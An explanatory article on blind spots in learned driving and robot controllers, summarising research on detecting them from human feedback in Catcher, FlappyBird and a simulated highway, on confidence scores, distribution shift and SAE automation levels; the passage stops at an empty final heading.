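# Human and machine blind spots in autonomous driving and robotics

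## What a blind spot is, and whose it is

Self-driving cars and many newer robots run on learned controllers, software that chooses the machine's actions and gets at least some of its behaviour from training on data. A learned controller has a blind spot where it repeatedly makes the same kind of serious mistake without any sign that it is wrong. In the usual example, engineers train a car in a simulator that has ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. On a real road, an ambulance comes up behind the car with its lights flashing. The car's software registers a large white car, for which the right response is to keep driving, so it keeps driving.

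Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used the missing emergency vehicles to motivate a method for finding such regions before they cause accidents. The comparison with a big white car comes from *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where two of the researchers worked. The case was hypothetical in 2018, but on 8 July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of their cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The letter describes the cars' behaviour but not its causes, so it doesn't establish that gaps in training were to blame.

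### How a controller learns, and what it can miss

In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers match. A program that labels camera images as "truck" or "pedestrian" typically learns this way. In reinforcement learning, the program, called an agent, tries actions without being told which are right. It receives a number called a reward after each action and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A state is the situation of the machine and its surroundings at one moment. Features are the properties the software uses to describe a state, such as the distance to the next vehicle or the lane the car is in.

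Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the goal of such learning as a formula, here slightly simplified:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The best policy π* has the highest expected total reward R over the states s and actions a it goes through, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number below 1. The expectation covers only the states that the training environment can produce. If no ambulance ever appears there, the car's behavior near one doesn't affect the total, so a policy can be optimal by this measure and still have no useful response to a siren.

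Developers train in simulation because it is cheap, nobody gets hurt, and modern simulators run thousands of robots at once. But no simulator matches the real world perfectly, and Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference the reality gap. Real materials deform where simulated ones stay rigid, and real battery voltage drops under load. Simulated people tend to follow preset motion patterns. A policy can also earn high scores by exploiting the simulator's errors, then fail on real hardware.

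The reality gap is one source of distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a controller trained on and those it meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that trained on daytime images and has to work at night. Researchers call this a covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct answers, such as the label "pedestrian" for a person crossing the road, stay the same. In a semantic shift, the model meets something it has no correct answer for, such as an ambulance when its only labels are "car" and "truck". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes distribution shifts as the norm in real use and cites lane markings that differ between cities.

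A controller's own actions can also cause a shift. Some policies learn by copying an expert's recorded driving, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains how their errors compound. Such a policy might steer slightly wrong and let the car drift towards the kerb. The expert seldom drifted, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The policy's next action is therefore less reliable and may take the car even further from anything in the data.

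### Two readings of "human blind spots"

The phrase "human blind spots" can mean gaps in the machine that a person can see, or gaps in the person. The 2018 work concerns gaps in the machine. Its human helper always knows whether an action is acceptable and is there to show where the controller goes wrong.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, dropped the assumption that the human helper is perfect. In their driving example, the controller has trained for a long time among cars and trucks but has never met an ambulance. The human recognises ambulances at once but is uncomfortable on highways full of large trucks and usually avoids them. Each has the strength the other lacks, but doesn't know the other's weaknesses. Both human and machine blind spots belong to the subject, because deciding who should act requires knowing where each goes wrong.

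| | Human does not err | Human errs |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller does not err** | Following another car on a dry, well-marked road in daylight | *Human blind spot:* merging between large trucks, for a driver who usually avoids them |
| **Controller errs** | *Agent blind spot:* an ambulance approaches and the car does not pull over | *Shared blind spot:* black ice looks like a wet road, and both keep up their speed |

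A hand-off, or transfer of control between controller and human, helps when it moves control from the one who errs to the one who doesn't. The human should take over when the ambulance appears, but taking over among the trucks makes the trip more dangerous, and taking over on the black ice makes no difference. The cells describe a particular controller and a particular person. A professional truck driver has no trouble merging between trucks, and a controller whose training included ice might slow down.

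### What does not count as a blind spot

A car that drives on past every ambulance is making a systematic error, whereas a driver who brakes slightly late once in a thousand stops, at no particular kind of junction, is making random ones. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a search method based on this difference. Errors that come from biased training data cluster together, so finding one helps locate others like it.

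In the controller's own records, however, a systematic error can look like noise. If an ambulance and a white car produce the same features, their outcomes are recorded together. A controller that passes nine white cars without trouble and obstructs one ambulance has a 90% success rate, and as MIT CSAIL points out, a majority vote would label that situation safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore count a simulator state as a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in even one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

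An unusual situation is not necessarily a blind spot. Trees of a colour that the simulator never showed are new to the controller, but they do not affect how it should drive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such differences distractor features and warn that they would cause many false alarms in outlier detection, which flags whatever differs from the training data. Outlier detection can also miss real danger, since an ambulance described only by its size, distance and lane is not unusual.

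The term "blind spot" also excludes cases where the controller's own uncertainty gives a warning. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues call wrong answers with low confidence "known unknowns" and wrong answers with high confidence "unknown unknowns". Developers can plan for known unknowns by making the car slow down or ask for help when confidence falls below a threshold, but unknown unknowns score above any such threshold.

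### Why a confidence score cannot reveal a feature the model never learned

Better confidence scores don't solve the problem, because a model computes its confidence from the same features as its answer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the hope behind much of the research on confidence that a well-calibrated model could return "I do not know" instead of a wrong answer.

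Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of pets. Every dog in the training set is black and every cat is white or brown. The pictures also show whiskers, noses and eye shapes, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn to use only colour. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, because the dog's colour clearly matches that of the cats in the training set.

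The general argument takes one line of mathematics. A typical classifier first turns an input x into features e(x). A second stage c turns those features into scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(c(e(x))\big)$$

If an ambulance and a white car have identical features, a controller that assigns 99% confidence to its output for the white car assigns the same confidence for the ambulance, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

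Identical features are the extreme case, but heavily overlapping features cause similar problems. Li and colleagues trained a small image network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard method could flag dogs as foreign by measuring how far their features lay from familiar ones. The method scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Such detection methods measure whether the model is unsure which known label fits, or whether its features look atypical, rather than whether the input belongs to the training distribution. The same team examined larger models, more data and groups of models that vote, and concluded that none of these removes the mismatch.

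These experiments used still images, and the detectors do reasonably well on some benchmarks, according to the paper. In a car, they would probably catch some unfamiliar objects. They are least dependable when a new object shares the features the controller relies on, as the ambulance does.

The ambulance problem has two versions, which call for different remedies. In the 2018 paper, the agent has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance, so according to the paper, more practice in the simulator cannot help. In the 2019 paper, the sensors detect the relevant feature, but the controller learned to ignore it because it never mattered in training. Examples of a person reacting to ambulances can then show which discarded feature to restore. In both versions, the correction has to come from someone who can tell an ambulance from other vehicles.

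### Who is watching the road

How much a person can do about a controller's mistake depends on whether that person is watching when it happens. The usual vocabulary for this comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout, gives the division of labour in plain words:

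- At Levels 0 to 2 the person is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.
- At Level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, and the person must take over when it requests this.
- At Levels 4 and 5 the system never requires anyone to take over. Level 4 works only under set conditions, Level 5 everywhere.

The standard uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task at Level 3 and above.

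At Level 1 or 2, the driver is a supervisor who watches a controller act and is expected to correct it or take over. SAE International gives the example of a driver who notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. The levels describe the role that the design assigns to people, not what they actually do. A driver who stops watching still has that role, so a car can have a responsible supervisor while nobody is looking at the road. Product names can make the driver's role even less clear. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

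A remote assistant has a much narrower job, which is to give a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere, without steering it. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's assistants answer requests from the ADS rather than continuously monitoring any vehicle, and the ADS can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

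How often driverless cars request help is unknown. The senator's office asked seven companies, and all of them declined to answer. The companies' practices also differ. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which SAE defines as remote driving rather than assistance.

With robots, the person's job is often to teach. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts factories, where engineers arrange everything to avoid surprises and supervisors handle the rare ones that occur, with autonomous robots, which meet situations nobody specified in advance. A person can teach such a robot by demonstrating the task while the software compares its own planned action with the person's. A mismatch is only weak evidence of a fault, since two different actions can both be fine. The person can also let the robot act and interrupt when its action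 is unacceptable. These corrections are clearer evidence, but they depend on the person noticing the mistake. If the person misses it, the lack of an interruption is recorded as approval, and the robot learns the person's blind spot.

A remote assistant and a Level 3 driver both wait for a request from the system. SAE also expects the Level 3 driver to notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre. But when a car's software misclassifies an ambulance as a white car, nothing has broken down. The software detects nothing unusual and sends no request, so only someone who is already watching can catch the mistake in time.

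## Mapping an agent's blind spots in two video games

A car whose software registers an ambulance as a white car cannot detect that it needs help. One way to address this is to train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong, using feedback from someone who can tell the difference. Ramakrishnan and colleagues introduced this idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. They trained a program to play a simple video game, changed the game in a way the program could not perceive, and used a helper's feedback to map the situations in which its learned behavior had become dangerous. The program could then ask for help in those situations and play alone in the rest.

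### Why more practice cannot help

The paper describes the same world at two levels of detail. The agent has only the simulator's states, s_sim. The real world has finer states, s_real, and several of them can collapse into a single simulator state, so that "white car behind" and "ambulance behind" both become "large white vehicle behind". The agent's policy π_sim picks one action for each simulator state. A helper, which the paper calls the oracle, has access to the real states and judges actions with a function A, which equals 0 for an acceptable action and 1 for an unacceptable one. In these symbols, a simulator state is a blind spot if at least one matching real state makes the agent's action unacceptable:

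$$\exists\, s_{real} \mapsto s_{sim} \quad \text{such that} \quad A\big(s_{real},\, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})\big) = 1$$

Further training in the simulator cannot help, because the policy has to choose the same action for both vehicles, and the agent should pull over for the ambulance but not for the car.

Retraining on real roads doesn't solve this problem either, because an agent that learned to pull over after one bad encounter would then pull over for every large white vehicle. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a separate model to estimate the probability that each simulator state is a blind spot.

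### Collecting feedback, and two kinds of noise

The oracle can either correct the agent, by stopping it and supplying a different action, or demonstrate the task. Demonstrations are probably less work because the oracle doesn't have to watch the agent. In one variant, the agent later reviews every mismatch between the oracle's actions and its own, and asks whether its own action would also have been acceptable.

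For comparison, the researchers also collected feedback at randomly chosen states, either by having the oracle judge the agent's action or by comparing the agent's action with the oracle's. Choosing states at random is unrealistic outside a game, because someone would have to place a car in one arbitrary traffic situation after another.

Each method produces a list of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels for every simulator state visited. These labels can mislead in two ways, one of which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call state representation noise. For example, the simulator represents white cars and ambulances as the same state, so their labels go into the same list. Even a long list with no "unacceptable" labels therefore doesn't prove that the state is safe.

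Action mismatch noise is the opposite problem, and it affects only feedback that compares actions without a review. If the oracle changes lanes slightly earlier than the agent would have, the agent records an "unacceptable" label for a safe state. An agent that trusted all such labels would ask for help constantly.

### Working out which states are blind spots

Suppose that 10% of all simulator states are blind spots, and that each visit to a blind-spot state has a 5% chance of exposing the error, because one in twenty of the large white vehicles there is an ambulance. Suppose also that the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, so a safe state never gets an unacceptable label. After ten acceptable labels in a row, the probability that the state is a blind spot has fallen from 10% to about 6.2%. After 50 it is

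$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95^{50}}{0.1 \times 0.95^{50} + 0.9} \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. More clean labels lower it further but never to zero, while a single unacceptable label would raise it to 100% at once. The result depends heavily on how rare the ambulances are. If only one vehicle in a hundred is an ambulance, the same 50 clean labels still leave a probability of 6.3%.

With action mismatch noise, safe states also collect some unacceptable labels, and the calculation needs one more number. For a state with k unacceptable labels out of n,

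$$P(\text{blind spot}) = \frac{\alpha\, u^{k}(1-u)^{n-k}}{\alpha\, u^{k}(1-u)^{n-k} + (1-\alpha)\, v^{k}(1-v)^{n-k}}$$

Suppose 10% of states are blind spots (α), and labels are unacceptable 40% of the time in blind spots (u) and 5% of the time in safe states (v). One unacceptable label in ten visits to a state lowers the probability that it is a blind spot from 10% to 1.4%. Three in ten raise the probability to about 70%, although a majority vote would still classify the state as safe.

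Nobody knows α, u and v in advance, so the researchers estimated them with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which two statisticians published in 1979 as a way to measure how often observers err. The algorithm first uses the share of unacceptable labels in each state as a rough estimate of the probability that the state is a blind spot. It then computes α, u and v from these probabilities, puts them into the formula above to get better probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing. Where the oracle judges the agent's actions directly, the researchers fixed v at zero, leaving only α and u to estimate.

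This covers only the states that came up during feedback. To extend the map to other states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify a state by a series of tests on its features. They gave more weight to states with more certain labels.

Blind spots are rare, so a forest could score well by labelling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers oversampled the blind-spot examples, repeating them until the two groups were the same size. A forest trained this way overestimates the probability of a blind spot, because blind spots are far more common in its training data than in the game. The researchers therefore held back 30% of the data for calibration and chose the probability cut-off at which the forest flagged about the same share of held-back states as Dawid-Skene had estimated to be blind spots.

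In the changed game, the agent follows its old policy until it reaches a state above the cut-off. It then queries the oracle for the best action, takes that action, and resumes its old policy.

### Bad fruit and copper pipes

In the first game, Catcher, a fruit falls from a random point at the top of the screen and the agent moves a paddle left or right along the bottom. The agent receives the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's two coordinates. During training, it earns more reward the closer the paddle is to being under the fruit.

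The changed game represents the real world. The left half of the screen is the same, but some fruits on the right half are bad. When the agent is near a bad fruit, its reward increases with distance from the fruit, and the agent loses 100 points if it is directly underneath. The agent's three numbers do not include the type of fruit, so it heads for the bad ones too.

In FlappyBird, which works similarly, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by flapping or doing nothing. It receives the heights of the bird and the upper and lower pipes, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipes. It earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and gets a small bonus for flying high. In the changed game, some pipes are copper, and strong wind near them makes flying high dangerous. There, the agent gets the small bonus for flying low instead and loses 100 points for flying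 high. The agent isn't told which pipes are copper.

The oracle was a program too. The researchers trained it on the changed game with the missing feature included, which let them estimate how much less reward each action would earn than the best one. A strict oracle accepted only the best action. A lenient oracle accepted most mistakes, and in Catcher it flagged only the 5% that lost the most reward. The lenient version seems closer to a person in the driver's seat, who doesn't grab the wheel every time the car is slightly off the ideal line.

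### How good the maps were

The researchers compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler ways of handling the labels, a majority vote and no aggregation. When the labels came from comparing actions at random states, Dawid-Skene was much better than both. The majority vote labeled most states safe because acceptable labels were much more common. When the labels came from a lenient oracle's demonstrations, Dawid-Skene did no better than the majority vote because so many safe states had mismatches.

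The source of the feedback mattered at least as much. The next table gives results for Catcher on states that did not come up during feedback. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the map flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Feedback in Catcher | F1, strict oracle | F1, lenient oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
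| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.453 | 0.152 |

Random states gave by far the best maps because they cover the whole game. Corrections and demonstrations leave gaps because they follow somebody's path through it. The two were about equal with a strict oracle, which objects to every imperfect move and so forces the agent onto the same path a demonstration would follow. With a lenient oracle, corrections were clearly better.

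What matters in the end is whether the map keeps the agent out of trouble. These are the FlappyBird results, with the share of moves on which the agent asked for help:

| FlappyBird | Reward, strict | Asked, strict | Reward, lenient | Asked, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
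| Demonstrations, actions compared | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked on 14% of its moves and closed a little under 60% of the gap between never asking and always asking. That is a large improvement for so few questions, but its score of −125 was still far below the 12.7 it got by always asking, and the remaining errors would be far too many for a car.

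The agent did worse with a map built from reviewed demonstrations than with no map. The paper gives no margin of error, so the difference between −373 and −316 may be chance. Even so, the review was meant to make the labels more accurate, and it did not help here.

### Why skilled demonstrations hide the danger

A skilled Catcher player moves away from a bad fruit as soon as it appears, so the recordings contain many states in which the bad fruit is far away and almost none in which it is close. The agent learned to move towards every fruit, so it will end up close to bad fruit, where the recordings offer almost no examples. A car trained to copy drivers is unreliable for the same reason once it drifts towards the kerb.

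The review makes the problem worse, though each step is reasonable. While the bad fruit is far off, the oracle moves away from it, whereas the agent would have moved closer. When asked about this mismatch, a lenient oracle answers that a small step towards a distant fruit is acceptable, so the state is recorded in the map as safe. In play, the agent approaches without asking until it is close to the fruit, where the map has no data and gives no warning.

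Without the review, the mismatch stays in the data as a false alarm. The agent asks for help while the fruit is still far away, and the oracle tells it to move off, so it never gets near the danger. The map is wrong about those distant states, but acting on it is fairly safe. In FlappyBird, the oracle also flies low well before a copper pipe. After the review, these early states counted as safe, and the agent flew high into the wind.

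An F1 score measures the map's accuracy, not the agent's safety. A developer who used it to choose between maps could pick one that leads the agent to ask questions at the wrong moments. With the reviewed map, the agent asks only 5% of the time, which might even look like a sign of competence.

Corrections avoid much of this because the agent chooses the path and the oracle steps in only when the danger is real. But the oracle also turns the agent away before it reaches the worst states, so those get no labels. When a round of Catcher began with the paddle already close to a bad fruit, the map had no labels for that situation.

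### What the 2020 version changed

To address this gap, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, used the correction data to estimate how the game moves from one state to the next. They then copied each unacceptable label a few steps ahead, to states the agent would probably have reached if the oracle had not stopped it. To see how much this could help, they also let the agent play without interruption and collected labels all the way into the danger zone, which nobody could safely do with a real car. In Catcher, the copied labels performed about as well as this unsafe method. In FlappyBird, they brought the reward closer to that of always asking. However, some copied labels may land on safe states, which makes the agent ask more often than it needs to.

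The researchers also combined demonstrations with corrections. They started with 250 demonstration labels in Catcher and 1,000 in FlappyBird, then added increasing amounts of correction data. The agent did better in both games than with demonstrations alone. A developer with a large archive of recorded driving might therefore benefit greatly from a short session with a supervisor in the car.

The 2018 oracle always demonstrated the best action, while the oracle in the new test picked at random among the acceptable ones. This produced many more meaningless mismatches, yet in Catcher, with 50,000 labels, the share of states that Dawid-Skene sorted correctly rose from 48% to 93%.

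This happens because Dawid-Skene sorts states into two groups based on their mismatches. A perfect demonstrator produces no mismatches on the left half of the screen, where nothing has changed, and some on the right. Dawid-Skene therefore separates the two halves, which puts many safe states together with the blind spots. A sloppy demonstrator produces mismatches everywhere, so the safe states look more alike, and the clearest remaining difference is between safe states and blind spots.

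The agent played worse despite the better sorting. Its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, and it asked for help on 15% of its moves instead of 29%. The algorithm had underestimated how common blind spots were, which pushed the cut-off too high. Its ranking of states still scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.6 for the perfect demonstrator. Using a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations to estimate the share of blind spots, and the rest on varied ones to find them, recovered much of the lost reward.

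The researchers also tried an agent that had not finished training in the simulator. According to the paper's abstract, dropping the assumptions that the demonstrator and the agent are perfect "helped our models to perform better". That holds for sorting the states, but less clearly for playing the game. The reward was 17.7 with a sloppy demonstrator and a half-trained agent, compared with 44.9 when both were perfect. A half-trained agent with a perfect demonstrator reached 53.9, but it asked for help on about half of its moves.

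### From games to roads

No human took part in any of these experiments. Even the sloppy oracle never chose an unacceptable action, so it had no blind spots. The team studied helpers with blind spots in its 2019 work on a simulated highway. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that people react late. By the time a supervisor brakes, the car may be two or three actions past the one that caused the problem, and the software has to work out which action prompted the correction.

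The games are also tiny, with states made of only three or five numbers. The method counts labels for each state, which works because the same states recur often. Two camera images are practically never identical, so each image would have only one label. The 2020 paper suggests grouping similar states first or reducing the images to a few essential features, but its experiments test neither.

The method also works only if blind spots follow a pattern in features the agent has. In Catcher, they occur only on the right half of the screen and close to the fruit, and the agent receives both positions. Similarly, an ambulance might be distinguishable by its size or colour even if the software has no category for it. If blind spots were unrelated to anything in the agent's data, the random forest could not predict them where nobody had given feedback.

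The definition is harder to apply outside a game. One unacceptable outcome in any matching real state creates a blind spot, however rare that state is. On a public road, almost every situation looks like some dangerous one, such as a parked car with a child behind it. Taken literally, the definition would cover most of driving, and the car would constantly ask for help. A usable version would have to weigh how likely the danger is and how much harm it would do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues list this weighing of errors against questions as future work. In their own maps, they count a missed danger and an unnecessary question as equally bad, although a developer could lower the cut-off to make the agent more careful.

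### The same problems in deep networks

Researchers who work with deep neural networks have since studied these problems one at a time, mostly without drawing on the 2018 paper. An, He and colleagues (2026) do not cite it in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, but they also map blind spots. They tested five robot-arm controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In each test they placed one irrelevant object on the work surface and changed only its position. The controllers failed in 15% to 58% of runs, and the failures clustered in particular places that differed between controllers.

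To find these places with few runs, An and colleagues divided the surface into 49 cells, ran the task 20 times with the object in each, and picked the cells where the failure rate was most clearly higher than elsewhere. The maps reached an average F1 score of 0.678. A method that concentrated the same number of runs on cells with many early failures scored 0.500, probably because it sometimes kept testing cells where those failures were due to chance. As in Catcher, spreading runs evenly worked better than following a promising path.

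The team then steered the arm by hand to record successful runs with the object in the bad places, and trained the controllers further on these recordings. Overall failure rates fell by 40% to 85%. More training did help here because the cameras show the object and the network can learn to ignore it. The Catcher agent has no such information about the fruit. "Blind spot" also has a narrower meaning in this work. It refers to places where a controller fails more often than its own average, so a controller that failed equally often everywhere would have none.

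*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses an idea very close to the copied labels of 2020 and tests it with real people. The agent drives in a simulator and receives 259 numbers as input. The software displays the agent's predicted path for the next second, and the person takes over if the path leads to a crash. The software then trains the agent to prefer the person's correction in that state and in the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the person would have preferred it there too.

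After 10,000 steps, 29% of them driven by the person, the agent completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. Copying a correction four steps ahead worked best. Going much further made the agent worse because the steering no longer suited the situation. However, Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the right action. They also use the corrections to change the agent's policy, not to map its blind spots, and changing the policy would not help an agent that lacks the feature it needs to choose the right action.

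Other teams have studied what a robot should ask and when. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that its demonstrations didn't cover well enough and requests feedback on them. *ReAP* (2026) trains a network to estimate the risk of a robot's action before the robot takes it.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of asking for help. Its agents master training tasks alone, then face changed tasks with help available from an expert they have never worked with. Unlike the agents in Catcher and FlappyBird, they get no feedback from the changed world before deciding when to hand over control. The team compared 23 methods in 19 environments. None was consistently the best, and all fell far short of the best possible policy for handing over control.

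To measure that gap, Danesh and colleagues needed a nearly ideal example of asking for help. Many benchmarks use human performance for this. The researchers instead trained a program directly on the test conditions, reasoning that people find it difficult to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help.

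## Choosing between human and agent on a simulated highway

The helper in the 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues has blind spots of its own, unlike the helper in Catcher and FlappyBird. The software has to choose at every moment whether the agent or the helper should act, although neither identifies its own weaknesses and nobody labels their mistakes.

The paper's driving example has three versions of the road. The agent trains in a simulator with trucks but no ambulances. The human gives demonstrations in a "demo world" with ambulances but no trucks. The real world has both. The agent can detect ambulances with its sensors, but it has learned to ignore them.

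### The same test for both parties

The paper measures how bad a mistake is with a value function. Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect in the real world after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The best action is π*(s), and π(s) is the action that a particular party would choose. A state belongs to that party's blind spot if the best action is worth more than the chosen one by a margin greater than ε:

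$$Q^*\big(s, \pi^*(s)\big) - Q^*\big(s, \pi(s)\big) > \varepsilon$$

This definition gives an agent blind spot when π is the agent's policy and a human blind spot when π is the human's. If pulling over for an ambulance is worth 40 points and carrying on is worth −60, the gap is 100, far above a threshold of, say, 10. Changing lanes a second too early might lose one point, which is below the threshold and so wouldn't count as a blind spot.

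The paper also requires the errors to be systematic, so a single serious mistake doesn't count as a blind spot. Nobody can apply the formula directly, because Q* and π* are unknown for a real road. The rest of the method therefore estimates the two blind spots from the agent's simulator records and the human's demonstrations.

### Finding the features that the agent ignores

The software first looks for information that the human uses and the agent doesn't. It does this by behaviour cloning, training a model to predict the human's action from the features of the situation. The researchers used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and kept the features with non-zero weights. Tree colour is dropped at this stage because it doesn't help predict what the driver does.

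Some of the remaining features merely duplicate what the agent already has. For example, the agent may measure the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, while the clone relies on a car detector in the camera. If the software treated the camera feature as missing knowledge, it would suspect an agent blind spot behind every car. A second procedure, greedy elimination, removes such duplicates:

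1. Put the agent's features and the human's features together, and measure how accurately a model predicts the human's actions from them.
2. Leave out each of the human's extra features in turn, retraining the model each time.
3. Discard the feature that the model can best do without, provided that accuracy is no worse than at the start.
4. Repeat until any further removal would lower the accuracy.

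On the highway, the remaining features should be those for nearby ambulances. The procedure removes features one at a time, so it can discard some that matter only in combination. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that it still kept enough of them for good performance.

### Turning disagreements into labels

The method treats the agent as perfect in the simulator, because the agent trained there at length. The clone predicts what the human would do in each simulator state, including those with trucks, and the method uses the agent's learned value function to calculate how much worse that action would be than the agent's. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the method labels the state a human blind spot.

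The demonstrations don't include rewards, and either the human or the agent may be wrong. The only clue is that the two would act differently, so the software checks whether one of the missing features is present. If the human pulls over for an ambulance and the agent would have driven on, the software labels the situation a blind spot for the agent. It assigns the blind spot to the human if the human swerves on an ordinary stretch of road.

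| | State from the simulator | State from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **Label for the agent** | Always safe | Blind spot if the two disagree and a missing feature is present |
| **Label for the human** | Blind spot if the predicted human action is worth much less than the agent's | Blind spot if the two disagree and no missing feature is present |

The swerve is probably a random error rather than a real blind spot, but labeling it a blind spot is still useful. Suppose the human makes a random error in 20% of ordinary situations and the agent makes none. Software that overlooked these errors would find no blind spot in either and give both an equal chance of driving.

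The rule favors the human when an ambulance is present. If a driver panics and stops in the middle lane, the driver still disagrees with the agent in the presence of a missing feature, so the rule attributes that error to the agent too.

### Estimating how common each blind spot is

Simulator data are easy to collect, while demonstrations are scarce. If 20% of 100,000 simulator states carried the human blind-spot label and 10% of 1,000 demonstration states carried the agent label, the raw training data would contain 20,000 human blind spots and only 100 agent ones. That 200-to-1 ratio would mostly reflect how easy each kind of data is to collect.

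To correct this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the percentages within each world are realistic even though the totals are not. They also assume that the simulator contains only human blind spots and safe states, and that the demo world contains only agent blind spots and safe states. If α_h, α_a and α_n are the real-world shares of human blind spots, agent blind spots and neither, then

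$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_n} = 0.20, \qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a + \alpha_n} = 0.10, \qquad \alpha_h + \alpha_a + \alpha_n = 1$$

The first equation gives α_h = 0.25 α_n, and the second gives α_a = 0.111 α_n. Substituting these into the third equation gives 1.361 α_n = 1, so about 73% of the real world is safe for both, 18% is a human blind spot and 8% is an agent blind spot. The ratio of human to agent blind spots is now a little over 2 to 1. The software repeats examples until the training data have these proportions, then trains two random forests, one to predict the human's blind spots and one to predict the agent's.

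### The hand-off rule and how well it worked

In each state, the forests estimate the probability p_a that the agent is in a blind spot and the probability p_h that the human is. The agent acts if

$$p_a \le p_h$$

and otherwise the human does. A tie goes to the agent.

The researchers tested this on a three-lane highway, where the car can move left, move right or stay in its lane. They also tested it in a new version of Catcher, where the agent trains on red and blue fruits of a single size and so learns to ignore size. The human sees only blue fruits, large and small. Large blue fruits are therefore the agent's blind spot, and small red ones are the human's.

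The researchers compared the rule with the agent acting alone, the human acting alone, and an "optimal" hand-off. The optimal version was a program trained in the real world, with rewards, to choose between the two at every step. The rule was developed without access to that world or its rewards, yet it did almost as well in both games. The agent and the human each earned much less alone. On the highway, rewards fell under all four approaches as agent blind spots became more common, because surrounding ambulances sometimes left no safe move.

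Two further tests show where the performance comes from. In the first, the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. Without the feature-selection step, the software treated red trees as a sign of danger. Because these trees lined every road, it always gave the human control and did only as well as the human alone. With feature selection and enough demonstrations, it matched the optimal hand-off.

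In the second test, the human also made random errors outside the blind spots. All the methods got worse, but the rule's performance fell least because it selects the agent wherever both can drive. It even beat the "optimal" hand-off, which had been trained with a human who made no random errors.

In all these tests, changing drivers was instantaneous and carried no penalty, so control could switch at every step. *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) adds a penalty for each switch and for each moment of human driving. In its simulated traffic, the software learned to use the machine when traffic was light and the human when it was heavy, and it chose the human more often when neither switching nor human driving was penalized.

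### Errors that both parties make

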